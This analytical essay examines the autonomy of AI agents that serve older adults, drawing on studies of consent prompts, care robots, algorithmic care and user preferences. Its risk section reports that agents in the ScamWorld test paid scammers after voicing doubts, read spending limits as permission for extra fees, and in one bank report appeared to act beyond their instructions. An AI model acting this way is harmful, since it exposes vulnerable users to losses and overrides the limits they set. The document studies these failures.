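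Suppose Joan's agent says, "I'm booking a car to Mill Road for Thursday. Say 'stop' within ten seconds to cancel." To stop the booking, Joan has to hear the message, understand it, realise that Mill Road is wrong, remember how to object, and do so in time. If each of these five steps independently succeeds with probability *p*, she stops the booking with probability *p*⁵. At *p* = 0.95 she would stop about 77% of such mistakes, and at *p* = 0.8 only about 33%. These probabilities are invented and real steps are unlikely to be independent, but the example shows how modest difficulty at each step can leave her unable to stop most mistakes.

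Slow responses, poor hearing and confusion affect different steps. Joan may understand the message but still be looking for the right word when the ten seconds run out. If she is hard of hearing, she may not know there was a message. If she is confused, she may hear it without connecting it to her appointment, or decide to object and then forget. An notes that hearing, information processing and problem-solving all decline with age, so one person may have several of these difficulties at once.

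If the agent needs her consent instead, silence does not count as permission, so the car stays unbooked if she replies late or is in the bathroom when the message plays. The mistake goes through only if she says yes to Mill Road. She might still do so without thinking it through, particularly if she is confused or used to agreeing with the agent.

Better messages could help with the hearing step. In *User-Centered Feedback Design in Person-following Robots for Older Adults*, Olatunji, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2020) ran a series of studies in which 35 people aged 62 and over walked along a corridor with a robot behind them. The participants preferred spoken messages to tones and continuous updates to occasional ones, although they wanted only basic information about what the robot was doing. A single chime before a ten-second countdown would not match those preferences well. Joan might still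 miss a better message, because her phone may be in another room, whereas the participants were paying attention to a robot a short distance away.

Waiting for consent can do harm. If a sensor detects that a man has fallen and he does not answer, few people would want the agent to wait for his permission to call for help. An agent that calls unless he cancels is safer, because the people least able to respond are the most likely to need the call. The choice between asking first and acting unless the person objects depends on whether a mistaken action or a mistaken delay would be worse. Acting unless the person objects is easier to justify for a booking they can cancel free of charge than for a payment they cannot recover.

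The user roles of Feng and colleagues can obscure the difference between requiring a person's approval and allowing them to object. At level 4, the approver must approve a consequential action before the agent takes it, while at level 3 the consultant can object by pausing an agent that is already working. Someone who responds slowly could therefore be better protected at level 4 than at level 3 for that action, even though level 4 gives the agent more autonomy.

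### The clinic ride, one stage at a time

Feng and colleagues assign a level to an agent as a whole, but the roles they define can also describe single stages. The table applies these roles to the agent that sent Joan to Mill Road and to two possible redesigns. One redesign asks before paying, "Shall I pay $18 for Thursday's 9:50 car to the clinic?" The other asks before planning, "Is Thursday's appointment at Mill Road, where your last six rides went?"

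| Stage | Original agent | Asks before paying | Asks about the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: which clinic Joan means | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Intention and plan: the car and pick-up time | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Execution: booking and paying | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Perception and interpretation: reading the confirmation | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Evaluation: comparing the ride with the goal | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Average** | **5.0** | **4.8** | **4.8** |

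The two redesigned agents have the same average, highest and lowest levels. Either could be labelled an "approver" overall, because each stops once for Joan's permission, but they protect her from different problems. The agent that asks about payment protects her from a surprising fare, but it refers to "the clinic", as she did, so she agrees and the car goes to Mill Road. The agent that asks about the clinic gives her a chance to catch the mistake, but she would not learn the price until after it had paid.

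Averaging the levels is dubious because they are only ranks. Reporting each agent's highest level would be more cautious, but that level is 5 for all three. The two redesigns have the same set of levels, so no single figure that ignores the order of the stages can distinguish them.

This matters when organisations use levels to decide how closely to govern an agent. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts the five user roles and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. An organisation with hundreds of agents needs a quick way to sort them. But if it recorded only "level 4" for both versions of Joan's agent, it would have no reason to examine the destination more closely in one than in the other.

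Sheridan and Verplank's scale, unlike the user roles, separates what an agent reports unprompted from what it reports only when asked. The original agent told Joan the fare afterwards without being asked, which is level 7. It would have mentioned Mill Road only if she had asked, which is level 8. Adding the address to its closing message would move the destination from level 8 to level 7. Joan would still be an observer at level 5 of the user roles, but she would have until Thursday to notice the address and cancel the car. A useful description of the agent would therefore list, for each stage, whether Joan decides, approves, can object or only hears about it later.

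### Two experiments with robots

Experiments on levels of autonomy in care are mostly small, and two of them show how much depends on what the researchers measured.

In *Improving the interaction of Older Adults with Socially Assistive Robots*, Olatunji, Markfeld and colleagues (2021) had a robotic arm set a table with a plate, a cup, a fork and a knife for 14 healthy adults aged 62 to 82. At the low level of automation, the arm asked for the person's consent before placing each item and waited for an answer on a screen. At the high level, it worked by itself, and the person could only start or stop it. The researchers assigned half the participants to each level. Everyone did the task twice, once with messages about what the robot was doing and once with messages that also gave the reason.

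| Average per session | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| Length of session | 239 seconds | 159 seconds |
| Time the person was active | 31 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Time the robot was idle | 156 seconds | 89 seconds |
| Time spent looking at the robot | 176 seconds | 136 seconds |

Asking for consent made the session about 50% longer and the person more active. The difference in active time is partly due to the study's design, because at the low level of autonomy the robot would not continue until the person answered. Olatunji and colleagues regard the extra activity as a benefit, since older people may lose skills that they stop using, but a task with four items on one table cannot test whether it helps people keep those skills.

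They also report that people at the low level looked at the robot for longer, and count this as greater engagement. But sessions at the low level were also longer, and people spent a smaller share of the average session looking at the robot, about 73% compared with 86% at the high level. People whose robot worked alone spent most of the session watching it, which is close to what Feng and colleagues mean by an observer.

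Participants took an average of about 21 seconds to take in and respond to the robot's messages at the low level and 5 seconds at the high level. The paper does not make clear whether the 21 seconds is for one question or a whole session. If it is for one question, a ten-second limit for objections would have been too short for many of these healthy volunteers. If it is the total for four items, participants took about five seconds for each, and ten seconds might often have been enough.

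The level of explanation alone had no significant effect on the delays or on the robot's idle time, but it changed some results in combination with the level of automation. The paper's discussion is inconsistent about which participants preferred less information, so the experiment gives little guidance on how much a robot should explain.

In the telepresence experiment, the 20 people playing a remote caregiver seemed to do better with high automation (the robot driving itself) on simple tasks and with low automation (driving it themselves) on complex ones. This finding rests on how they rated their own success on a five-point scale. For the simple task, they rated themselves 4.32 with high automation and 3.74 with low. For the complex task, they rated themselves 4.16 with high automation and 4.50 with low.

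The number of people who completed every part of the task does not show the same pattern. On the simple task, 17 of the 20 did so with high automation and 19 with low. On the complex task, 11 did so with high automation and 10 with low. These differences are too small to support either the original conclusion or its opposite. The complex task included looking for objects on the floor that could cause a fall. Only 9 of the 20 found the object in the robot's path with high automation, and 8 with low. For a family relying on such visits to keep a parent safe, these misses matter more than how well the drivers thought they had done.

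Olatunji and colleagues let participants in the high-automation condition switch to driving the robot themselves, and 12 of the 20 did, nine of them during the complex task. Some were unsure what the robot was doing, some found it stuck between obstacles, and some had given it a wrong instruction. Half of those who switched later went back to automatic driving. The researchers counted a trial as completed with low automation if the participant did more than half of the work by driving, so the completion figures are not a clean comparison of the two levels. The switching suggests that people may want to change the level of automation during a task, provided they can tell when something has gone wrong.

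Neither experiment included frail older people. The table-setting volunteers had no physical disability and travelled to the laboratory by themselves, and most liked learning to use new technology. The people driving the telepresence robot averaged 29 years old, and 14 of the 20 had a technical background. Healthy volunteers' preferences may also be a poor guide to other people's. In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025), healthy older adults who discussed an imagined care agent wanted to control it, while those who saw themselves as declining wanted it to take control on their behalf.

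The experiments also did not require the robot to work out what a person meant from a sentence, which language models have made newly possible. Participants instead chose a plate or a fork on a screen, or clicked on a place on a map. Joan's errand went wrong when her agent had to interpret her request, so neither experiment can show which level of autonomy would have helped her. Participants could also watch the robot work, whereas Joan could not see her agent choose Mill Road.

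## The older person's own autonomy

Scales of agent autonomy don't measure whether the older person is directing her own life, so a designer who wants to protect personal autonomy needs a separate account of it. Suppose two neighbours each have an agent that buys their groceries every Friday without asking. One chose it because she is tired of shopping, and she could switch it off tomorrow. The other never wanted the agent, which her son set up, and she doesn't know it has an off switch. Both agents are at level 5 of Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user is an observer, but only the first woman is directing this part of her life.

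### Four dimensions of personal autonomy

Miso Kim's *Exploring Autonomy as a Design Principle* (2024) draws on philosophy, psychology, medical ethics and feminist theory to present an account of autonomy for people who design services for older adults. The account has four dimensions, which An adapts to conversational agents (software that people talk or type to).

| Kim's dimension | An's version for agents | Example |
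|---|---|---|
| Power to make decisions: making informed choices without coercion | Decision-making autonomy | Older adults on low incomes wanted advice from an agent on whether to see a doctor |
| Capacity for action: using available resources to reach one's own goals | Goal-oriented autonomy | Older adults wanted an agent to gather financial information for planning their retirement |
| Sense of control: feeling able to influence one's life and surroundings | Control autonomy | Older adults wanted to adjust exercise reminders and manage what an agent records and shares |
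| Self-governance: managing one's actions responsibly among other people | Social responsibility autonomy | An found no study, but suggests asking how people could use agents responsibly in a nursing home |

The first example comes from a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person plays the part of the software. Because seeing a doctor was expensive, participants were willing to accept an agent's recommendations if it told them the advice came from validated sources. They wanted the agent to do more of the thinking. An still counts this as decision-making autonomy, which makes sense if the advice leaves people better informed and free to ignore it.

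An changes the third dimension the most. Kim's sense of control is a feeling, whereas An's control autonomy depends on mechanisms such as settings and off switches. People can have one without the other. Isaiah, the widower whose son monitors him through an Alexa speaker, may feel entirely in control of his music, while someone with a full page of privacy settings may feel helpless.

The literature covers the fourth dimension slightly more than An's table suggests. *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* (An, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 72 papers, describes a study in which Amazon Echo speakers increased tension within families. In one example, the older person's conversations with the device disturbed what everyone else was doing. An agent that suits its user can therefore still bother the people she lives with.

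An agent can also raise one dimension of a person's autonomy while lowering another. For example, the agent that repeats Mary's last grocery order adds to her capacity to act but takes away some of her power to decide.

### Deciding, carrying out and delegating

Care homes and home-care services had conflicts over autonomy long before they had AI agents. In *Autonomy in Long Term Care*, Bart Collopy (1988) argued that such conflicts can arise when people overlook basic distinctions within the concept of autonomy. Collopy set out six distinctions, two of which apply directly to AI agents.

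One distinction is between decisional autonomy, the ability to make decisions, and executional autonomy, the ability to carry them out. Maitland (2012), in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, illustrates it with Mrs. White, an 83-year-old widow who has broken a hip and lives alone in a cluttered apartment. A home aide helps her for 15 hours a week, and she has refused her nurse's suggestions of more help or a move to assisted living. Mrs. White can make that decision, but she may not be able to do everything that living alone requires. Collopy warned that people too often mistake physical frailty for cognitive frailty, and then take over decisions that the person only needed help carrying out.

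The other distinction is between direct and delegated autonomy. A person acts directly when she does something herself, and by delegation when she has someone else do it. She can delegate only the task itself, or some of the decisions as well. If Mary tells an agent, "Two pints of milk and a brown loaf," she has decided what to buy and delegated only the shopping. If she says, "Get me something nice for Sunday," she has also delegated part of the decision, and she may like being surprised.

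Collopy's remaining distinctions contrast competent with incapacitated autonomy, authentic with inauthentic, negative with positive, and immediate with long-range. Immediate and long-range autonomy can conflict in a medicine routine. A man who tells his agent to stop nagging him today is exercising immediate autonomy, but he may be undoing an arrangement he made to stay out of hospital.

### The argument from substitution

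Pesch (2025), in *Designing for human autonomy*, asks whether the autonomy of machines compromises the autonomy of people. There is a simple argument that it must:

1. Personal autonomy consists in deciding and acting for oneself.
2. A more autonomous agent takes over more of the deciding and acting.
3. Therefore, a more autonomous agent reduces the older person's autonomy.

The argument fits cases such as Mary's repeated grocery order, but it is much less convincing as a general claim about agents.

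#### Premise 1: deciding and acting for oneself

Older people give this premise some support. *Older People's Experience of Autonomy with Durable Products* quotes research that found three main qualities in how they perceive autonomy: making their own decisions, completing tasks independently, and having the means to achieve their goals. One care-home resident quoted in *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences* wanted to "make my bed myself". A robot that made the bed would take away a task this resident wanted to do, even if it asked first.

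People can delegate tasks without losing autonomy. A company director whose assistant books her flights is no less autonomous than one who books them herself. When Ramdin, Kim and colleagues (2018) asked older people in residential settings what autonomy meant, the key idea was the ability to make their own decisions. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, freedom generally concerns the ability to act, while autonomy concerns whether the desires that move a person are her own. On that account, if Mary wants fish on Friday for her own reasons, she is autonomous about her supper even if someone else buys it for her.

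The premise is more plausible in a weaker form. Deciding for oneself matters in general, and acting for oneself matters for the tasks that a person values doing. A man who is proud of his cooking loses something when an agent orders his dinner, even if he picks the menu, while his neighbour may be glad to stop cooking. A designer has to ask each person which tasks they value doing, because a list of tasks doesn't show this.

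Feminist theorists developed the idea of relational autonomy, which holds that relationships and institutions can strengthen or weaken a person's ability to make choices and act on them. *Self-worth systems in aging societies* (2026) treats this as a middle position between valuing only independent choice, which may overlook how much support people need, and valuing only protection, which may end up justifying paternalism. The paper's alternative is "supported agency", in which older people may need assistance, but their preferences, histories and authority to decide still shape their care.

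Relational autonomy is not always a reason to use an agent. Mary and her daughter may decide the week's meals while writing the shopping list together, with the daughter remembering that the last fish pie was too salty. If an agent took dictation instead, Mary would still formally make every decision, but she could lose the conversation in which she makes up her mind.

Delegated decisions can also become outdated. *Respect for Autonomy and Dementia Care in Nursing Homes* criticises treating consent as a one-off authorisation. That model suits a single operation, but nursing home care lasts months or years, and each conversation with a resident is a chance to revise an earlier decision. The same applies to standing instructions for an agent. If Mary approved a weekly order in March and her doctor told her to cut down on salt in June, her approval may no longer reflect what she wants in July.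 Delegating preserves her autonomy only while she can find out what the agent is doing and change it.

#### Premise 2: what the agent takes over

This premise follows almost directly from the definition of agent autonomy. Collopy's distinction offers only a limited way around it. An agent could take over all of the carrying out and leave the deciding to the person, but carrying out a task involves many small decisions, such as which brand of margarine to buy and what to buy instead when the shop has run out.

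The philosopher George Agich (2003) gives a reason to take those small decisions seriously. He argues that liberal accounts of autonomy and individual rights are insufficient for long-term care. As Maitland explains, Agich contrasts "ideal" autonomy, in which a person reflects on clear alternatives, with "actual" autonomy, which shows in the habits and dispositions of daily life. Moving to a nursing home calls for ideal autonomy, while getting groceries to someone at home is more a matter of actual autonomy. An agent that swaps Mary's usual margarine for a cheaper one therefore interferes with her actual autonomy, although she never consciously chose the brand.

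Asking her about every item would not solve the problem. She has bought the same margarine for forty years without comparing it to others, and having to choose from ten options on a screen would make a habitual purchase tedious. An agent that learned her habit and followed it might respect her better, provided she could easily tell it that she wanted a change. Premise 2 is therefore largely true, but taking over a small decision does less harm when the agent makes it as she would have.

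#### The step to the conclusion

The argument also assumes that the agent takes over decisions and actions *from the older person*. But Mary's daughter does the shopping now. If a week's groceries involve ten decisions, Mary might currently make three and her daughter seven. An agent that made five and brought the other five to Mary would be far more autonomous than an ordinary shopping website, yet Mary would make two more decisions than she does now. The effect on the older person's autonomy therefore depends on who was making the decisions before the agent arrived.

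Many frail people could not do a task at all before an agent took it over. Horowitz, Silverstone and Reinhardt (1991) studied autonomy in families that cared for a frail older relative and found little evidence of serious conflict over it. Both the older people and their families saw the disability itself as the major obstacle to autonomy, and the relatives were more sensitive to autonomy issues than the older people were. The study predates today's agents by decades, and help from a daughter may feel different from help from software. Still, if the main obstacle is that someone cannot read a screen or leave the house, an agent that gets around it can add to her autonomy even if it does most of the task.

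The argument still supports a narrower warning, that an agent reduces an older person's autonomy when it takes over a decision or activity she was managing and wanted to keep, or when she cannot take back what she has handed over. Finding out how often this happens requires evidence.

### Huang's studies of algorithmic care

The most direct evidence on how older people experience such systems comes from China. *Perceived Algorithmic Care Intensity and Older Adults' Autonomy in Community Smart Care* (Huang, 2026) combined interviews, an experiment and a survey. All three examined community care services, which used wearable devices, home sensors and automated alerts rather than agents built on language models.

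Huang first interviewed 15 people aged 60 and over in Hangzhou who had used or come across such services. They appreciated the alerts, the health monitoring and having fewer tiring medical visits. They became more uneasy when a system moved from displaying information to making judgements and shaping their care. Huang turned expressions such as "many things are no longer decided by me first" and "it feels like there are always eyes in the house" into questionnaire items.

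The later studies centre on two feelings drawn from these remarks. Huang calls the first decisional substitution, the feeling that a system presets, guides or handles matters a person used to judge for herself. The second is perceived surveillance, the feeling that the system constantly observes and records her.

#### The experiment

Huang recruited 255 people aged 60 and over from two large communities in Hangzhou and analysed answers from 233, whose average age was about 70. Each read one of two short descriptions of a care system. In the low-intensity version, the system recorded and displayed basic information, and the older person and community staff mostly discussed what support to arrange. In the high-intensity version, it continuously collected data on activities, routines and health, and automatically produced reminders, risk alerts and care suggestions, which then shaped the person's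 care. Staff were present in both. Participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

| Average score (1 to 7) | Low intensity (115 people) | High intensity (118 people) | Difference in standard deviations (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling replaced in decisions | 4.13 | 4.43 | 0.35 |
| Feeling watched | 3.95 | 4.27 | 0.34 |
| Perceived autonomy | 4.06 | 3.66 | −0.42 |

An effect of −0.42 is modest. If scores in both groups followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the high-intensity group would report less autonomy than a randomly chosen person from the low-intensity group about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The vignettes may have been too similar to produce a larger effect, since participants rated the intensity of the two systems at 4.79 and 4.11.

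Huang then estimated how much of the fall in autonomy each feeling accounted for. The high-intensity vignette raised the feeling of being replaced by 0.30 points, and each extra point of that feeling was associated with about 0.24 points less autonomy, so this feeling accounts for 0.30 × 0.24 = 0.07 points of the fall. The same calculation gives 0.08 points for feeling watched. Together, the two feelings account for about 39% of the total fall of 0.40 points.

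Huang randomly assigned people to vignettes, which supports the claim that the high-intensity vignette lowered perceived autonomy. The study gives less support to the two routes, because it did not randomly assign the feelings they involve. Someone might read a vignette, picture having little autonomy, and for that reason say that the system replaces her judgement.

The bigger difficulty in using these results to choose a level of agent autonomy is that the two vignettes differed in several ways at once. The high-intensity system monitored continuously, made its own inferences and influenced what happened next, and it came with less staff discussion. Huang therefore raised the level at several of Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages together. The fall in the older person's autonomy might have come mostly from the monitoring, in which case an agent that made the same decisions without continuous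 sensors would do less harm. It might equally have come from the reduced discussion with staff. An experiment with four vignettes that varied monitoring and decision-making separately could tell these effects apart.

The experiment also had no group without a system, so it cannot show whether the milder system raised or lowered perceived autonomy compared with ordinary care. Perceived autonomy under that system was close to the middle of the scale.

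#### The survey

To see whether the pattern held outside an imagined scenario, Huang surveyed people in Hangzhou and Ningbo who had used or been exposed to at least one smart care service in the past year, such as health monitoring or an emergency call device. The analysis covered 298 people with an average age of 72, who rated their overall experience with the services they had used.

People who saw more algorithmic involvement in their care reported less autonomy. A rise of one standard deviation in perceived involvement was associated with a fall of 0.36 standard deviations in perceived autonomy. This time the two feelings accounted for about three-quarters of the association, and the rest was not statistically significant.

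Perceived involvement was less strongly linked to the feeling of being replaced among people with high digital literacy, the ability to understand and use digital technology and online health information. Each extra point of perceived involvement was associated with a 0.56-point increase in that feeling among people with low digital literacy, and a 0.24-point increase among those with high digital literacy. Huang suggests that people who understand a system can treat its output as a suggestion, while others take it as a decision already made. For the feeling of being watched, digital literacy had no significant effect.

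Huang concludes that digital literacy protects older people against feeling replaced but not against feeling watched. This is plausible, since knowing how a sensor works does not stop it from recording. But the estimated effects of literacy were −0.17 on feeling replaced and −0.07 on feeling watched, each with a standard error of about 0.05, and a rough calculation suggests that the difference could easily be due to chance. The survey is good evidence that literacy eases the feeling of being replaced, but it does not settle whether literacy also slightly eases the feeling of being watched.

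Huang's cross-sectional survey measured everything at one time, so it cannot show what caused what. A woman who already feels that others run her life may notice every reminder and rate her services as highly intrusive. People in worse health may have both more monitoring and less autonomy, but the main analyses adjusted only for age, gender and education, not health. The survey also cannot show whether people get used to such systems or come to resent them more.

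Both studies measured feelings, which correspond to Kim's sense of control rather than to An's mechanisms. Neither recorded whether anyone overruled a suggestion, switched off a sensor or got the care arrangement they wanted. Feelings matter in themselves, since a person who feels managed in her own home is worse off even if she controls every setting. But they are an unreliable guide to actual control. Isaiah, for example, would probably report little surveillance because he does not understand that his son is watching.

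Huang recommends clear limits on monitoring, easier ways to opt out, prompts that suggest rather than command, and continued discussion with people. These recommendations fit the findings, although neither study tested any of them.

### What older people say they want from an agent

Researchers often ask older people whether they would prefer a reactive or a proactive agent. *The New Social Image* (2026) explains that a reactive system needs user input before it helps, while a proactive one acts without an explicit request. The two differ in who starts a task, which is separate from who makes the decisions once it has begun. Joan's ride agent was reactive because it did nothing until she spoke, but it then chose the clinic, the car and the pick-up time without consulting her.

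An and colleagues' review found only four studies that discussed how much control older adults want over an agent. In one, participants preferred reactive agents because they wanted to keep full control over decisions, including the decision not to do an activity. In another, people accepted unprompted exercise reminders that they could turn off. Elsewhere, participants wanted to review and approve any health data before it went to a doctor. They cared about the impression the data gave as well as its accuracy, and one wanted the agent to pass on the message "I'm a happy person."

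The preference for reactive agents rests on rather thin evidence. For *User Requirements Analysis of an Embodied Conversational Agent for Coaching Older Adults*, Santini, Stara and colleagues (2021) held focus groups with 60 people in Austria, Italy and the Netherlands about an animated coach for healthy living. The participants were 55 and over, in or near retirement, and had no long-term care needs. They discussed comic strips and mock-ups, not a working product. When the researchers rang back during the pandemic, only 27 agreed to answer more questions, and many of the others had no interest in thinking about a theoretical system they had never used. Their views are useful for designing such a coach, but we can infer little from them about what a housebound woman of 86 would want from an agent that orders her food.

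When researchers ask about particular tasks, older people often want a more proactive agent. The 20 people in one study that An and colleagues reviewed hoped that an agent would keep an up-to-date daily plan, monitor whether they followed it, and decide when to remind them about things like medication. In focus groups with 25 people who lived alone, the most important reason for having a smart speaker was to get help in an emergency such as a fall.

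Some of this apparent contradiction may arise because people think of being bossed around when asked about agents in general, but of lying on the floor when asked about a fall. Another study in the review found that older adults will often give up some control and privacy for something useful, particularly if it helps them keep living independently. They may not object to an agent acting first if they chose the task and can stop the agent.

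Older adults also worry that the help will make them dependent, a fear reported in five of the studies. Some of Santini and colleagues' participants were afraid that an agent would replace their own thinking and decision-making, or that having it fetch things such as slippers would leave them inactive and no longer in control of their lives. People who lived alone feared that quick answers would weaken their motivation to think critically and learn. An off switch does not fully address these fears, because the feared change is gradual and someone may have lost the habit of doing a task herself by the time she wants to turn the agent off.

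The evidence for these preferences is limited. The review covers papers published before 2024, and most of the systems in them were much less capable than current agents. Of the 78 studies in the 72 papers, 65 had fewer than 50 older participants.

An and colleagues propose matching the agent's role to a person's stage of ageing. People who manage with little help would get an agent that assists while they stay in control. Those with specific impairments could delegate more, and those who need extensive care would get an agent that handles whole parts of a task for them. This is sensible for carrying out tasks, but Collopy's distinction shows the danger of applying it to decisions as well. Mary cannot get to a shop, so by this reasoning an agent might take over her shopping entirely, even though she is still as able as her daughter to say what she wants for supper.

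## Risks to older users at each stage

An agent can stay within the tasks an older person has delegated and still do them badly. The harm depends on the stage at which the mistake happens and whether anyone can notice it. Factors such as memory, hearing, isolation and unfamiliarity with the software are a better guide to whether the person will notice than age alone. An 85-year-old woman who spent her career in accounts may spot a wrong charge sooner than her grandson would. A 66-year-old man who has lost much of his hearing may miss spoken warnings.

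### Misreading the request

Joan's agent went wrong at the first stage, when it took "the clinic" to mean Mill Road. Unfamiliarity with language models could make such mistakes more likely. For example, a first-time user may leave out an address because she assumes the agent already has it. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) describes an experiment on moral persuasion in which only 9 of the 74 older participants had ever used an LLM, compared with 47 of the 56 younger ones. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted AI.

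An and colleagues cite research in which older adults struggled to remember or find the right commands for earlier voice assistants. An LLM agent accepts ordinary speech, which removes much of that difficulty, but its failures can be harder to notice. When an earlier assistant did not recognise a command, it usually said so or did nothing. An LLM agent can nearly always find a plausible reading of a request, so when it misunderstands, the user may hear nothing odd.

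Clarifying questions help if the person can answer them. In *Helping the Helper* (2026), people aged 60 and over judged LLM-generated questions meant to clarify a technology problem. They were confident in their answers but found answering only moderately easy. The researchers measured how participants felt about the questions, so the evidence that older users suffer more from misread requests remains indirect.

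### Plans built on wrong health information

If an agent starts from a wrong fact about someone's health, it can carry out every later step correctly and still do harm. *RubRIX* (2026), a checklist for AI answers to people caring for someone with dementia, lists errors such as incorrect dosages, superseded medications, old guidelines presented as current and support groups that do not exist. A caregiver has a chance to question a wrong dose from a chatbot, but an agent might put the dose straight into a reminder schedule. The checklist does not show how common these errors are.

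*Are older adults using ChatGPT for medical advice?* cites a review in which 88% of studies of LLMs in medicine reported incorrect or incomplete output, and nearly half reported unsafe output. These are percentages of studies rather than of answers, so a study that found one bad answer in a hundred would count towards the 88%.

A recent model, ChatGPT 5.2, did well on a narrow topic. In *Quality, readability, and patient safety of ChatGPT-generated responses to fall-related questions*, a panel of clinicians rated its answers to ten common questions about falls and home safety. They judged three excellent and seven satisfactory with minimal clarification. Five of the ten were harder to read than experts recommend for patient materials, so some people could misapply correct advice.

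Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, tested whether people notice wrong advice. They showed 115 people short chatbot conversations about five health problems and asked whether the advice was accurate. The table gives the participants' answers for the five conversations in which the advice was wrong.

| Subject of the wrong advice | Thought it accurate | Neutral | Thought it inaccurate |
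|---|---|---|---|
| Headache with visual disturbance | 36% | 23% | 42% |
| Chest pain | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| Rash | 22% | 20% | 58% |
| Child with high fever | 17% | 11% | 71% |
| Heartburn | 11% | 12% | 77% |

Participants did worst on headache and chest pain, for which a delay can be dangerous. About 30% disagreed with accurate advice on a child's fever. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion.

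Denecke and Gabarron found no significant link between age and trust in the advice, but they recruited people aged 18 to 65, and only 19 participants were 55 or over. The result therefore provides almost no evidence about people in their eighties. They also labelled the advice accurate or inaccurate themselves, without having a clinician check the labels.

Surveys of older people measure their confidence in spotting false information, not their skill at it. In the National Poll on Healthy Aging's *How Older Adults Use and Think About AI*, half of 2,883 Americans aged 50 and over were not confident that they could tell when AI information was wrong. The share was 57% among those in fair or poor physical health and 49% among the rest. An earlier poll asked about health misinformation in general. According to the University of Michigan's *Most older adults don’t trust AI-generated health information*,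 low confidence in that poll was more common among people with poor memory or a disability that limits their activities. People who doubt their judgement may check more carefully, so these figures do not show who would be fooled.

*Generative AI and health misinformation*, a review, cites lower health literacy and heavier reliance on chatbots as reasons people overlook errors. Both vary widely among people of the same age. Testing people in their seventies and eighties with advice that clinicians had checked would be more useful than another poll. It would still overstate how well protected an agent's user is, because participants would read the advice, whereas an agent may act on it without showing it to anyone.

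### Unwanted payments, messages and disclosures

The most detailed evidence on unwanted payments comes from a software test with no human users. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites, including fake shops, investment schemes and rental listings, and gave agents based on six language models ordinary errands to do on them. Every site showed a sign of the fraud before the final step. Depending on the model, the agents went through with the scam in 11% to 35% of runs. They paid in 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but complied with only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

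The agents could usually recognise these scams. When Wu and colleagues asked them directly whether a site was legitimate, the agents identified 95% of the sites that had deceived them during an errand. In 45% of the deceived runs, the agent had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One agent questioned a $150 deposit that would go to a private owner and, according to the website, would not count towards the rent, but it still paid the deposit.

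Agents that voiced a concern but went ahead usually cited the user's request as their reason. Some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. If Mary set a $50 limit on a birthday present to protect herself, such an agent might take it as permission to pay a $20 "activation fee" as well.

The test had no human comparison group, so these results do not show whether an agent is easier to fool than the person it works for. *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (2026) cites several studies in which older adults were more susceptible than younger groups to phishing (messages or sites that trick people into giving away information). An agent might therefore shop more safely than some users would. But when the agent shops, the user no longer sees the page. A woman with poor eyesight who would never send money to a stranger could have refused the deposit if someone had read her the terms.

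The test is also a limited guide to ordinary shopping. Each agent began on the scam site, so the results do not show how often agents would reach such a site on their own. For about half of the sites, the researchers added the sign of fraud, based on documented scams. Several of the models were lighter and cheaper than their developers' best.

Large US banks have detected customers' AI agents inside bank accounts, and some agents appeared to act independently of their instructions, according to unnamed sources quoted by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, from CBS News, reports Mills as saying that in many cases customers had given an agent their username or password. That breaks most banks' rules even when the customer wants the agent there. Some banks cannot tell whether a customer directed what an agent did. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said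 that the bank had not seen "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. The report shows that agents have this access, but it does not give customers' ages or count losses, so it does not show that older customers have been harmed.

Getting money back after an agent's mistaken purchase may be difficult. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* explains that a bank may treat the purchase as authorised, much as if the customer had lent someone a card. The article relies on one source, the chief executive of the identity-verification company Nametag, and names American Express as the only card provider that protects customers against incorrect AI purchases. It advises customers to contact the bank quickly. Shame can delay this, and *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* notes that many fraud victims hesitate to report what happened. Someone who lives alone may also have nobody else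 to notice the charge.

Fraud statistics show how much is at stake when someone can move an older person's savings, but they mostly measure losses to criminals who deceive people directly and don't count errors by caregiving agents. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion to internet crime in 2025, about 60% more than in 2024, according to FBI figures in AARP's *New FBI Report*. Of that, $352 million involved AI, for example in calls that imitated a relative's voice. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that the AI-related losses came from 3,143 complaints, an average of about $112,000 each, although a few very large losses could account for much of the total. The FBI did not track this category in 2024, so there is no trend yet.

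An agent can harm an older user by disclosing private information, even when no fraud is involved. For example, an agent cancelling a lunch might tell the host that the user has a medical scan that day. Some payments can be reversed, unlike a disclosure. In the United States, mainstream chatbots fall outside the privacy rules that protect health information in medical settings, according to *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026). Researchers have studied this risk less than payment risks, and it is unknown how often agents reveal too much about older users.

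### Missed emergencies and false alarms

A monitoring agent can miss a fall or report one that never happened, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of a woman's falls but also sends her son one false alarm a week. If she falls twice a year, only about one alarm in 28 is real. After some months, her son might respond promptly to only half of the alarms, and she would then get quick help for about 48% of her falls. A less sensitive monitor might detect 80% of her falls and send one false alarm a month. If her son kept responding promptly to 90% of those alarms, she would get quick help for 72% of her falls. These numbers are invented, but they show why a detection rate measured in a laboratory may not predict how safe someone is at home.

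Poor hearing makes false alarms more likely, and living alone makes missed falls more dangerous. If a woman reading in the next room does not hear the agent ask, "Are you all right?", it may call an ambulance she does not need. If the agent misses a real fall, a woman who lives with her husband still has someone to find her, but a woman who lives alone may lie on the floor until the next visit.

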